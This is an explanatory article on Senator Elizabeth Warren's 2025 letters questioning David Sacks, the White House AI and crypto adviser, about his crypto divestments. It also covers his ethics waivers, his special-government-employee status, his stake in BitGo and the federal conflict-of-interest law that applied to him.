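# Senator Warren's 2025 letter to David Sacks on his crypto holdings and divestment

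## What was David Sacks's White House post, and which conflict-of-interest rules applied to it?

On 6 March 2025 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. She asked when he and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, had sold certain crypto investments, and what ethics waivers and financial disclosures covered him (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks was by then helping to set federal policy for an industry he had invested in, and he had kept his position at the firm.

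That arrangement was not unlawful in itself. No government-wide statute bars officials from owning investments, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the law limits the government work they may do while they own them. How much the law restricted Sacks's work depended on the kind of post he held and on what he and his firm still owned.

### A part-time post

President-elect Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024. Sacks, a former chief operating officer of PayPal, had co-founded Craft in 2017 and co-hosted a popular technology podcast. The position was new, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). Trump said Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and crypto. Sacks would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a federal advisory committee. His title was Special Advisor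 for AI and Crypto, and "czar" was an informal label.

The job carried no legal authority of its own, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024). Sacks could only advise the people with the power to issue regulations or drop enforcement cases. In a Washington Post interview carried by the NZ Herald, he described the role as "being a bit of a bridge" between Silicon Valley and Washington. His lack of formal power made little difference under conflict-of-interest law, which covers advice as well as decisions.

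On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets, with Sacks as chair. Its members included the heads of 11 federal agencies, among them the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *White House Announces First Steps Toward New Policies Supporting Cryptocurrencies*, a briefing by Chorazak, Drylewski and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. The group did not include the banking regulators. Agencies had until 22 February to identify every regulation affecting the sector and until 24 March to recommend which to rescind or change. The group had until 22 July to send the president its proposals, including a framework for stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar). It also had to evaluate whether the government should keep a national stockpile of digital assets.

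Sacks did this work part-time. Soon after the announcement, Nover reported in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* that Sacks would stay at Craft. Fortune reported on 20 December 2024 that the role "was created for him", and that Trump's team scaled it back because Sacks did not want to divest from Craft or become a full-time employee, which would have meant a formal confirmation process. Warren quoted the Fortune report in a letter of 5 May, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The claim about confirmation is doubtful, since presidents appoint most White House advisers, including full-time ones, without a Senate vote. Sacks wrote on X the same day as Fortune's report that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge" of the industry. His post confirms that the role was designed to be part-time, but not the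 motive that Fortune reported.

### How a venture capital partner earns money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys stakes in young private companies and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. On customary industry terms (Craft's own may differ), a firm with a $500 million fund charges its investors a management fee of about 2 percent a year, or $10 million, which pays for salaries and offices whether or not the investments do well. If the firm eventually sells the fund's holdings for $1.5 billion, the partners keep about a fifth of the $1 billion profit, or $200 million, as "carried interest". The partners usually also put some of their own money into the fund and earn a return on it like any other investor.

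Most of a successful partner's income therefore comes late in a fund's life. A fund commonly runs for ten years or more, so a regulation that helps one of its companies in 2025 could raise the partners' payout in the 2030s, long after a temporary adviser has left the government.

These interests are also much harder to give up than cryptocurrency. Bitcoin trades around the clock at a public price, and an owner can sell even a large position quickly. Shares in a private company are not traded on an exchange, so the seller has to find a buyer and negotiate a price, often at a discount. The company or its other shareholders may also have the right to block the sale or to buy the shares first. Carried interest is even harder to sell, because it is a claim on profits that may never arrive, and partners generally cannot transfer it without consent. An official can therefore sell all his cryptocurrency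 and still have a large financial stake in crypto companies.

### What Section 208 forbids

The main conflict-of-interest law is Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is willful.

The official must have participated "personally and substantially" in a government matter. The Code of Federal Regulations defines personal participation as taking part directly or actively supervising a subordinate who does. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not determine the outcome. Approving one critical step can be enough, but knowledge of a matter or formal responsibility for it is not enough alone. The statute lists recommendations and "the rendering of advice" as forms of participation, so an adviser can violate it without signing anything.

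The official must also have worked on a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific persons or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways qualify, but a change to the way all taxpayers calculate depreciation does not. Ethics lawyers use the term "particular matter of general applicability" for one that affects an identifiable group, such as one industry, but names no parties. Rules for stablecoin issuers clearly fit that description, while policy on a technology that most of the economy uses is harder to classify.

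The law also requires a financial interest that the official knows about. The interest can be the official's own or that of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, a prospective employer or any organization that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee. Warren's May letter describes Sacks as a general partner of Craft. As long as he served there, Craft's interests counted as his, even if he sold his personal holdings.

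Finally, the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, a phrase that comes from the regulation, not the statute. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the government's action to the interest; a gain that comes only through growth in the general economy does not count. An effect is predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility that it will occur. The size of the gain or loss does not matter for this test.

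The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive branch ethics rules, has exempted some small holdings, mainly of publicly traded securities. It told agencies in a July 2022 legal advisory that cryptocurrency does not qualify for these exemptions, so an official who owns any amount needs another way to comply.

### Recusal, divestiture and waivers

Suppose an adviser owns 1 percent of a $500 million private company that issues stablecoins, a stake worth $5 million. Her office asks her to help draft a rule for the dozen or so firms in that business. The rule would probably raise the company's value by 10 percent, which would earn her $500,000. She cannot start work as things stand, because drafting is personal and substantial work, the firms are an identifiable class, and the effect on her stake is direct and predictable.

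She can recuse herself, which means staying out of the drafting and not supervising the people who do it. She keeps her stake, and if her colleagues adopt the rule, she can lawfully keep the $500,000 too. She usually doesn't have to put her recusal in writing, although the regulation describes a written record as often prudent, so a proper recusal can leave little for a senator to inspect. Recusal works badly when the matter is central to the job. In the regulation's example, an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an engine manufacturer is in line for promotion to a post developing a new fighter aircraft, and the Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of the promotion.

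She can also divest. If private buyers insist on a 20 percent discount, she receives $4 million for her shares and gives up any gain from the rule. An agency that orders a sale normally allows no more than 90 days, and the ban on participating stays in force until the sale goes through. Regular employees directed to sell may be able to defer tax on their gains, but the tax code excludes temporary officials like Sacks. If the adviser also works for an investment firm that holds shares in the same company, selling her own shares does not lift the ban on drafting the rule.

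The adviser's remaining option is a waiver under Section 208(b)(1). She must describe the matter to the official responsible for her appointment and fully disclose her interest. Before she begins, that official must conclude in writing that her stake is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the integrity of her work for the government. For White House staff, the president has delegated the power to grant waivers to the White House counsel. With a waiver, the adviser can draft the rule, keep her stake and collect the $500,000.

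Whether she should get a waiver is a matter of judgment. OGE's regulations allow the official deciding on it to consider the dollar value of the interest, its share of her total assets, the importance of her role and the sensitivity of the matter. If the adviser has $200 million, her stake is 2.5 percent of her wealth, and the official could plausibly conclude that it will not sway her. If she has $8 million, the stake is more than 60 percent, and that conclusion would be hard to defend. The rule enriches her by the same amount in both cases. Reasoning from percentages makes waivers easier to justify for very wealthy appointees, and it does little to answer the objection that appointees should not profit from their own rules at all.

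Section 208(b)(3) sets a looser test for temporary officials who sit on federal advisory committees such as PCAST. The appointing official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The White House used the (b)(1) test for Sacks's work as crypto adviser, as Warren's May letter records, so his expertise alone could not justify the waiver.

The official granting a waiver must consult the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) beforehand "when practicable", formally or informally, and must send OGE's director a copy afterwards. The regulation does not require OGE to agree, so a statement that the White House consulted OGE does not show that OGE approved.

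### What changes for a special government employee

Sacks served as a special government employee (SGE), a temporary official whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. OGE counts any day on which an SGE receives government pay or performs more than minimal tasks, as Warren and seven colleagues in Congress explained in a September letter (Senator Warren's office, 2025). An afternoon of meetings can therefore count as a full day. A year has about 260 weekdays, so the even split that Sacks described would have taken him to the limit. His count of days was later disputed.

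Section 208 explicitly covers SGEs, so Sacks's status did not exempt him from it. The status mattered more for his outside income. Section 209 of the same title forbids anyone outside the government to pay an official for government work, but it does not apply to SGEs. The September letter argued that Sacks could keep working for Craft and being paid by it only because he was an SGE. That overstates the effect of Section 209, which also exempts any official who serves without government pay. But other rules restrict what senior political appointees in regular posts may earn outside, and Sacks would have had difficulty remaining an active partner if he had served full-time.

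His status also affected what the public could learn about his finances. Senior officials generally file a public report, OGE Form 278e, which lists their assets and income in value ranges. Others in sensitive posts file a confidential report. Which report an SGE files depends on pay and days served, so Warren asked Sacks in March whether he would serve more than 60 days and whether his pay would exceed GS-15, the top grade of the standard federal pay scale.

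An SGE whose pay is below the threshold files confidentially, however many days he works. *Employment of sixty days or less*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an SGE paid above the threshold file confidentially too if ethics officials do not expect him to work more than 60 days in the calendar year. If he passes 60, he must file a public report within 15 days of the sixtieth. Someone working two and a half days a week reaches 60 days in 24 weeks, so on the schedule Sacks had announced, his pay was likely to determine whether he had to file publicly. An adviser who takes no government salary can work well past 60 days without filing publicly.

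Under Section 208(d), anyone may request a copy of a waiver, though the agency can redact material exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The public can therefore read the government's reasons for waiving a conflict, but the form listing the official's holdings remains confidential. Warren objected in May, writing that without Sacks's disclosure form, nobody outside the government could verify the facts the White House had relied on.

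## What did Warren ask, and what answers did she get?

Warren wrote to Sacks four days after Trump announced on social media that the government would hold a reserve of cryptocurrencies. Trump named five, and Sacks had held all of them, either directly or through a fund. Sacks said he had already sold. Warren asked for exact dates and documents, and asked who else had known about the announcement in advance.

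### From the token announcement to the summit

On Sunday 2 March, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had directed Sacks's working group to move forward on a "Crypto Strategic Reserve" that would include XRP (a token associated with the payments company Ripple), SOL (Solana) and ADA (Cardano). Just over an hour later he added that bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, would "obviously" be at the heart of it. The January order that set up the group had named no tokens, as Ishmael (2025) noted in *Trump sparks crypto rally by saying more coins to be in reserve*.

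XRP rose 32 percent within hours, Solana 27 percent and bitcoin 11 percent, according to McGrath (2025) in *XRP and Solana soar then falter as Trump announces plans*. Suderman (2025) reported in *Trump's announcement that he wants a U.S. 'Crypto Strategic Reserve'* that prices were roughly back where they had started by Monday afternoon, on a day when new tariffs also pushed stocks down. Someone who bought $100,000 of XRP just before the first post would have made about $32,000 by selling at the peak, but almost nothing by holding until Monday afternoon. Advance knowledge of the post was therefore worth a lot only to people who sold quickly.

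Users of X soon pointed to Sacks's own investments. He replied that Sunday that he had sold all his cryptocurrency, including bitcoin, ether and SOL, before the administration began. Other users had attached to a post a note claiming that he had large indirect holdings through Bitwise, a company that manages crypto index funds. Sacks called the note "a lie". He wrote that he had owned $74,000 of a Bitwise fund, had sold it on 22 January and would provide an update at the end of his ethics review, according to The Block's *Trump's Crypto Czar David Sacks says he sold crypto holdings* (2025). That sale came two days after the inauguration, so his statements are consistent only if "cryptocurrency" excludes shares in a fund that holds it.

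Craft had separately invested in Bitwise itself in 2017. On 4 March, Craft updated its website to show that it had exited in January 2025. A source close to the firm said the exit came before the inauguration, according to CoinDesk's *David Sacks Quietly Divested From Crypto Company at Center of Conflict*. If both accounts are right, Craft sold between 1 and 19 January. Bitwise's chief executive, Hunter Horsley, then wrote on X that Sacks had told him more than two months earlier that he and Craft had to sell, and that they had not wanted to (ChainCatcher, *Bitwise CEO confirms that David Sacks, the AI and crypto chief*, 2025). Horsley's account fits a January sale, but he gave no exact date, and as the head of a crypto company he had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Sacks.

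On Thursday 6 March, Trump signed an order that was much narrower than his posts had implied. The White House's *Establishment of the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and United States Digital Asset Stockpile* (2025) directed the Treasury to keep bitcoin the government had acquired through forfeitures and penalties, and allowed it to look for ways to acquire more at no cost to taxpayers. Other forfeited tokens would go into a separate stockpile, and the government could not buy more of them without further executive or legislative action. The order named no token except bitcoin. The prices of all five tokens plunged that night, according to Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures*.

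Warren's letter bears the same date and says Sacks announced the order "tonight". She sent it on the morning of Friday, 7 March, and gave it exclusively to Axios. Sacks was due to chair a White House meeting of crypto executives that day, and she urged him to address his conflicts of interest there. Reuters reported in *Crypto leaders meet at Trump's summit with strategic reserve in focus* (2025) that the guests included Zach Witkoff, a co-founder of Trump's crypto business, World Liberty Financial. In the public part of the meeting, transcribed in Trump's *Remarks at the White House Digital Assets Summit* (2025), Sacks thanked the president for his commitment to "legal fairness" and called on guests to speak, but nobody mentioned the letter or Sacks's investments.

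### The overlap with Bitwise

Warren noted that the five largest holdings of the Bitwise 10 Crypto Index Fund at the end of January were bitcoin, ether, XRP, SOL and ADA, the same five tokens that Trump named in March. Craft had invested in the company that ran the fund, and neither Craft nor Sacks had documented when they sold. If Craft still owned its stake on 2 March, a policy from Sacks's working group could have benefited his firm, and under Section 208 the firm's interests counted as his.

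Craft would have gained less directly than the matching lists suggest, because it owned part of the fund's manager and not the fund's tokens. A manager typically earns a yearly fee based on the value of the fund's assets. For example, if the fee is 1 percent and the fund holds $1 billion, the manager earns $10 million a year. If token prices rise by a fifth and stay there, the fee rises to $12 million and the manager becomes more valuable. A jump that disappears within a day adds almost nothing. Craft's stake would therefore have benefited from lasting government demand for the tokens. The brief spike on 2 March could enrich only people who held tokens or fund shares and sold them in time.

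The match is weak evidence of favoritism. As Axios pointed out, the same five were the largest cryptocurrencies by market value, excluding stablecoins and BNB, the token of the exchange Binance. A fund that concentrates on the largest tokens would have had them at the top whoever its investors were. Sacks gave Bloomberg the same explanation, saying that Trump "just mentioned the top five cryptocurrencies by market cap", according to CryptoSlate's *David Sacks says market 'reading too much' into Trump mentioning altcoins*. But Trump's first post named three smaller tokens and left out the two largest, so he was not working down a list by size.

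The sale dates matter more than the match, because if Craft sold in January, it had nothing left in Bitwise to gain from an announcement in March. Statements from Craft, Sacks and Horsley all suggest that it did sell by then. But each of them had an interest in the matter, and none had published a contract or trade record when Warren wrote. Warren also raised the possibility that people close to Sacks had sold during the price surge. She based this on a phrase in a Yahoo Finance article and offered no evidence that anyone had done so.

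In part of the letter, Warren presented three recent decisions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as favors to insiders, but she did not accuse Sacks of having had a part in them. In the last week of February, the SEC had dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase, whose chief executive was about to attend the summit. It had also asked a court to pause its fraud case against Justin Sun, a crypto founder who had put $75 million into World Liberty's tokens. Its staff had declared that most meme coins (tokens built around jokes or celebrities) are not securities, which could help the coins that Trump and his wife had launched in January.

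### The nine questions

Warren asked Sacks to immediately publish any financial disclosures he had filed and to answer nine questions by 14 March. In the first three, she asked whether he had filed disclosures with OGE, what his status as a special government employee was, which matters he had recused himself from and whether he had received any ethics waivers. She then asked for the exact dates when he sold his bitcoin, ether and SOL and when Craft sold its stake in Bitwise, with documents for each sale.

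Warren asked about waivers, and the White House had already issued Sacks one for crypto matters on 5 March, the day before the date on her letter. The press reported on the document on 14 March, her deadline. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) was among the reports that covered the sales it described. Warren thus learned part of what she had asked from a public document rather than a reply.

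The other six questions were mainly about other people:

- How did the White House make sure that its crypto policy staff obeyed conflict-of-interest law?
- Who knew about Trump's posts in advance, and did any of them own the tokens or buy them in the weeks before?
- Who helped Trump choose the tokens for the 2 March announcement?
- Did anyone direct him to write the second post, and why did he name bitcoin and ether separately?
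- Why did the plan change between 2 March and 6 March?
- Who helped choose the tokens for the reserve and stockpile that Sacks announced on 6 March?

Sacks might not have known all of this, particularly what other people had traded. The order largely settles the last question. Warren wrote on the night of the signing that it was unclear whether the stockpile would hold a selected group of tokens, but under the order it holds whatever tokens other than bitcoin the Treasury obtains through forfeiture, so nobody had to select them.

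Politico later published an account of how the 2 March announcement came about. An employee of Brian Ballard's lobbying firm approached Trump several times that weekend at a donor event at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, and gave him a message to post. Trump realized only after posting it that Ripple was a client of the firm, and he was furious, according to the excerpt in Political Wire's *How a Lobbyist Burned His Influence with Trump* (2025). This account would help explain why the first post promoted XRP and left out bitcoin, which Sacks's explanation does not.

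Politico's account also makes it less likely that Sacks chose the tokens. TradGov's *Trump's shrinking crypto inner circle* reports that one person who had been meeting with him and Bo Hines, another White House crypto official, doubted that either man had known the post was coming. One unnamed person's guess is weak evidence, though, and neither account establishes whether anyone bought tokens based on advance knowledge.

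Sacks did not answer Warren. In a 5 May letter to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that he had "failed to respond". No later written reply appears to be public, and when she wrote to him again in September, she cited her March letter without mentioning a reply.

Sacks came closest to a rebuttal in posts on X that week, before Warren wrote to him. CoinDesk reported that he called the idea that successful business people enter government to make money "a lazy and stupid narrative" and said public service had forced him to disrupt and sell off his business interests. He may have been right about his motives, but Section 208 applies regardless of an official's motives, and his argument did not include the dates Warren wanted.

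### The 130-day limit

On 17 September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had passed the 130-day limit for special government employees. He had started on or around 20 January. If he had worked every calendar day, his 130th day was 29 May. Counting only business days, it was 25 July. (One hundred and thirty weekdays from 20 January would end on 18 July, and five federal holidays add another week.)

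The letter came on the administration's 167th business day. If Sacks had spent half of those days on government work, as he had said he would, he would have used about 84. To pass the 130-day limit by then on weekdays alone, he would have had to do government work nearly four days a week. The members did not claim to know that he had passed it. They quoted Craft's explanation that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House's statement that it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar. They also cited a news report in which a White House colleague said he had "no intention of leaving".

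Whether those explanations are valid depends on which tasks are too minor to make a day count. OGE's main guidance is *Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees* (Cusick, 2007), a memo by its director at the time. Under it, paid days always count, but an unpaid day need not count if the person only fills in personnel forms, sends a brief message or does a little reading at home. A day with many messages should count even if each is minor, and so should weekend work.

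Location makes little difference under this rule. An adviser who spends three days a week in Washington and handles several substantive calls on each of two days in California uses five days a week, not three, and reaches the limit in 26 weeks instead of 43. Craft's explanation therefore did not settle the matter. The White House described roughly the right test, but outsiders could not check how it had applied it without a list of the days.

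The members asked for that list, the name of whoever was keeping count, and details of any official work Sacks did outside Washington. They also asked for his SF-50, the form that records a federal appointment, and set a deadline of 1 October. The White House did not respond to a request for comment, according to Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks*.

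Exceeding the limit would also have had milder legal consequences than the members implied. They warned that Sacks would be "undermining the careful balance" behind the special status and quoted Cusick on the importance of counting days, but they left out his explanation of how the limit works. An agency estimates in advance and in good faith how many days a person will serve, and the resulting status holds for the whole year even if the person exceeds 130. A 131st day would not have made Sacks a regular employee or made it illegal for Craft to pay him. It would have mattered more for the following year, because the agency has to make a new estimate and take the previous year into account.

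Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026. He told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters. According to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, an administration official confirmed his exit, and Sacks had not served the 130 days consecutively. Neither report gives the total number of days he worked or mentions that the White House had released a log of them.

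Without a log, the count is hard to explain. A total of 130 days over the 14 months since the inauguration averages a little more than two days a week, which is plausible for a part-time adviser, but the limit applies to a 365-day period. If Sacks's first year began on 20 January 2025, only 66 calendar days of his second had passed when he left, too few for him to have used up 130. The White House may have counted back over the preceding 365 days, since the statute refers to "any period" of that length, or his formal appointment may have started after the inauguration. The SF-50 that the members requested should show the start date.

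### Why the letters could go unanswered

Neither letter obliged Sacks to reply. Congress compels testimony and documents through committee subpoenas, and Republicans controlled the committees of both chambers in 2025 and 2026. As the banking committee's senior Democrat, or ranking member, Warren could not issue a subpoena herself. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2017 that individual members of Congress, including ranking members, have no authority of their own to conduct oversight, and that the executive branch may therefore treat their letters as voluntary requests. The September announcement, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), called the second letter an investigation, but the signers had no more power to demand answers than Warren had in March.

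A letter can still attract press coverage, put a question on the record, and help make the case for new legislation. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, who led the September letter with her, had recently introduced the SEER Act, a bill that would have made public the financial disclosure Warren requested from Sacks and required OGE's agreement for his waivers.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, which the law firm WilmerHale published that month, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Warren would normally be next in line to chair the banking committee, but the new Senate still has to make its committee assignments. With a Democratic majority, she could ask the committee to subpoena the records Sacks did not provide.

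Some of her questions would be easier to pursue than others. Craft and Bitwise are private companies, and the date Craft sold its stake in Bitwise is an ordinary business record. The White House could resist questions about who advised Trump on his posts by claiming executive privilege, which presidents of both parties have used to protect conversations with their advisers. Such disputes can last for years. The White House would have a weaker claim to privilege over a conversation with a lobbyist at a donor event.

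## What had Sacks sold, what did he keep, and what did the waivers allow?

Most of what is public about Sacks's investments comes from two White House waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. Officials wrote them to justify letting him make policy for industries he was still invested in. The waivers name many companies and give some percentages, but they don't give his total wealth and include few dates for his sales, so they don't show how much he stood to gain.

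### The crypto sales

David Warrington, the White House counsel, issued the crypto waiver in a memo to Sacks dated 5 March 2025. Weiss attributed the memo to OGE, which made it look like the finding of an outside ethics agency rather than that of the president's own lawyer.

By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, at least $85 million of it his. Both figures are minimums, so Craft's part was probably somewhere around $115 million. Dolor (2025), in *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments*, listed what they had sold:

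- bitcoin, ether and SOL
- Sacks's position in the Bitwise 10 Crypto Index Fund
- shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood
- stakes in private digital asset companies
- interests in crypto venture funds, including Multicoin Capital and Blockchain Capital

According to the memo, Sacks sold his bitcoin, ether and SOL before he took the White House job. By his own account, he sold the Bitwise fund after the inauguration, and on 5 March he was still "in the process of divesting" three digital asset holdings. Warren quoted that phrase in her letter of 5 May to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee, and asked whether he had finished divesting. The coverage made the sales sound more complete than they were, as in the headline of NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings*, which puts them before he took the job.

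She also asked about his interest in funds run by Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. Warrington had expected the price of those funds to become fixed. Unless the price is fixed, a seller has a stake in policy until the sale closes, because policy changes could alter what he receives.

Sacks received the waiver just over six weeks after he started work, and it covered only what he did afterwards. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said he had been "recused from participating in any matters that could affect his financial interests" until he sold them or received a waiver, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The law required that recusal, but the timing raises doubts about it. Sacks had chaired the president's crypto working group since 23 January, and Trump signed the bitcoin reserve order on 6 March, one day after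 the waiver, so the order was presumably drafted before the waiver. If Sacks took part in that work, it was lawful only if the order was unlikely to affect anything he still owned. Warren had asked in March which matters he was staying out of, and Huston did not name any in her statement.

### What he kept

Sacks kept stakes, through Craft, in private crypto companies that together made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. The largest, at about 2.5 percent of his assets, was in BitGo, which stores digital assets for institutions and other clients. Lightning Labs, which develops software for faster bitcoin payments, made up about 1.1 percent. The rest together made up under 0.2 percent. The New York Times counted 20 crypto investments that he or Craft had retained, so most of them must have been very small relative to the rest of his fortune.

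The 3.8 percent left out Sacks's investments in the Beldore Fund, which tracks the S&P 500, and in AL Venture, a platform for venture investing. Both held digital assets or might buy them later, and Warren asked OGE to recalculate the percentage with them included. The Beldore Fund would probably add little, since crypto companies are a small part of the S&P 500, but AL Venture's effect is harder to estimate.

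### What the crypto waiver allowed

Warrington waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", in the words quoted by The Lever. Sacks could therefore work on a stablecoin law or rules for all crypto custodians. The quoted words do not cover a matter between the government and a single company, such as an enforcement case against BitGo or a decision on its licence.

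The Lever's term "blanket" waiver is slightly too strong, given the exclusion. But the exclusion restricted Sacks little, because his job was to advise on policy for the whole industry and he had no authority over individual licences or cases.

The White House acknowledged that Sacks's work could change the value of his own investments. It argued that the investments were too small a part of his assets to be likely to affect the integrity of his service, which is the test in Section 208. Warrington also noted that the conflict rules for special government employees rest on the understanding that they serve "on a temporary basis", which Warren and her colleagues later cited against Sacks in their letter.

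*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) quotes Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, who said after reading the crypto waiver, "This is graft." She later called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis (Michigan Public, 2025), and in an NPR (2025) interview she compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance."

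A waiver is only partly like a pardon. A valid waiver makes lawful what would otherwise be a crime, and it would make a later prosecution very difficult, even under another administration. But unlike a pardon, it cannot forgive past conduct, and it depends on the official having fully disclosed the interest. If Sacks had left out a significant holding, the waiver might not protect him. Only the disclosure form would show whether he had, and it was not public.

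Clark's complaint about the quality of the analysis is harder to dismiss. Among the factors that OGE's regulations let Warrington consider, the holdings' small share of Sacks's wealth favored a waiver, but his role leading the group that was writing the policy did not. Warren asked OGE how it would weigh the sensitivity of the matter when regulators were warning that crypto could cause another financial crisis.

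### Why 3.8 percent settles little

Neither waiver gave the total value of Sacks's investments, so the percentages can't be converted to dollar amounts. For example, 3.8 percent would be $38 million if the total were $1 billion and $76 million if it were $2 billion. Warren asked OGE for the total, and for proof.

BitGo's records can be used to estimate Sacks's total assets roughly. The Times put Craft's 7.8 percent of BitGo at more than $130 million, using the company's 2023 valuation. Only part of that belonged to Sacks, because outside investors own most of what Craft's funds hold. If his share was a tenth, or $13 million, and that was 2.5 percent of his assets, he had about $520 million. If his share was a quarter, he had about $1.3 billion. These figures are also illustrations, and they assume that Warrington used the 2023 valuation. Sacks's private crypto stakes would have been worth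 up to about $20 million in the first case and $49 million in the second.

The calculation also shows how much the waiver's method favors a fund manager. Section 208 treats the interests of an official's firm as his own, and Craft's interest in BitGo was several times larger than the share that would eventually go to Sacks. If Warrington compared only that share with Sacks's personal wealth, as the reported percentages suggest, he left out most of Craft's stake.

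### BitGo goes public

BitGo was also the clearest example of the conflict. It provides services to stablecoin issuers, and in spring 2025 Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a bill to regulate stablecoins, on CNBC and worked to advance it in Congress. When the bill passed in July, BitGo celebrated on its website, saying its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. In September it filed to go public.

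Jessica Hoffman, Sacks's spokeswoman, told the Times that the act "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". She may well be right, but a benefit shared by a whole industry is still a financial interest under Section 208, which is why Sacks needed a waiver to work on the bill.

Three Craft funds held 7,421,851 BitGo shares, according to the company's prospectus of 21 January 2026. This was 7.75 percent of the main class of stock before the offering and 6.90 percent after it. The funds sold none of their shares in the offering. The prospectus names Sacks as a managing member of the funds' general partner who "makes investment and voting decisions" for them. It lists Brian Murray, a BitGo director, as an affiliate of Craft without such power over the shares. BitGo relied on information from its shareholders for this part of the document. If that information is accurate, Sacks still controlled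 how his firm voted its shares in a crypto company a year into his job as the president's crypto adviser.

At the offering price of $18, BitGo was worth about $2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Firm BitGo, Backers Raise $212.8 Million in US IPO* (2026), and Craft's shares about $134 million. That was close to the Times's estimate from the 2023 valuation. The price has since fallen a long way:

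| Date | BitGo share price | Value of Craft's 7,421,851 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2026 (offering price) | $18.00 | $134 million |
| Highest price since listing | $24.50 | $182 million |
| 12 August 2026 | $4.99 | $37 million |
| 28 September 2026 or later | $7.26 | $54 million |

The August price comes from FinancialContent's *BitGo Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock* (2026), and the high and last prices come from Google. The values assume Craft still held every share. Early investors usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing. Such an agreement would have kept Craft from selling until July, after Sacks left the White House in March.

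There is no evidence that Sacks made money on BitGo while in office, and his funds did badly on paper if they kept their stake. He could still have had a conflict, because the legal test is what an official stood to gain or lose when he did the work. In mid-2025, a company preparing to go public had a good deal to gain from a favorable stablecoin law.

### The AI waiver

The White House posted a second waiver, covering AI, on 13 June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his stakes in developers of large AI models and in "hyperscalers", the companies that run the biggest cloud computing networks. These included stakes in xAI, Meta and Amazon.

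Sources disagree about when Sacks received this waiver. Loizos wrote that the White House issued it in June, while the Times dates both waivers to March. The Times published the memo with its article, so its March date more likely comes from the memo itself, and the June date from when the memo was posted. The date matters because Sacks negotiated a sale of American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates in May, and only a March waiver could cover that work.

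If the Times is right, the White House kept the waiver off its website for at least ten weeks. Warren's May letter deals only with crypto, so she probably did not know that an AI waiver existed.

Sacks did not have to sell most of his technology portfolio. He and Craft kept stakes in hundreds of software and hardware companies, and the Times counted more than 400 with links to AI. The White House reasoned that many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but conceded that many probably would later. That concession weakens the argument, because a company that adopts AI in 2027 can still benefit from policy made in 2025.

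The White House also said Sacks had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. The figure depends on which companies the White House chose to count, and it combines finished sales with ones that had only begun.

### What the sales cost him

On his podcast in December 2025, Sacks told his critics that he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" of investments, NPR reported. The crypto waiver supports a figure that large only if Craft's sales count as his. At least $85 million of the crypto sold was his own, so he might have needed to sell another $115 million in AI and other holdings to reach even $200 million personally. That is possible, but the waivers do not give the value of those sales.

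Sacks was also paid for the investments he sold, so his costs were any later gains he missed, any discount he accepted for a quick sale, and the tax. Hoffman said Sacks's government role had cost him money rather than making him any.

The tax was probably substantial, since Sacks could not defer it as a regular official might have. If nearly all of the $85 million was long-term profit, he would have owed about $20 million in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent. He would have owed tax whenever he sold, so the financial disadvantage of divesting was having to pay it sooner.

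Regular officials defer the tax by obtaining a certificate of divestiture from OGE and reinvesting in permitted assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. In April 2025, the watchdog group American Oversight asked OGE for any certificates issued to Sacks and 15 other people (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2025). OGE must release such certificates on request (Campaign Legal Center, 2025), but there should be none for Sacks because he was not eligible.

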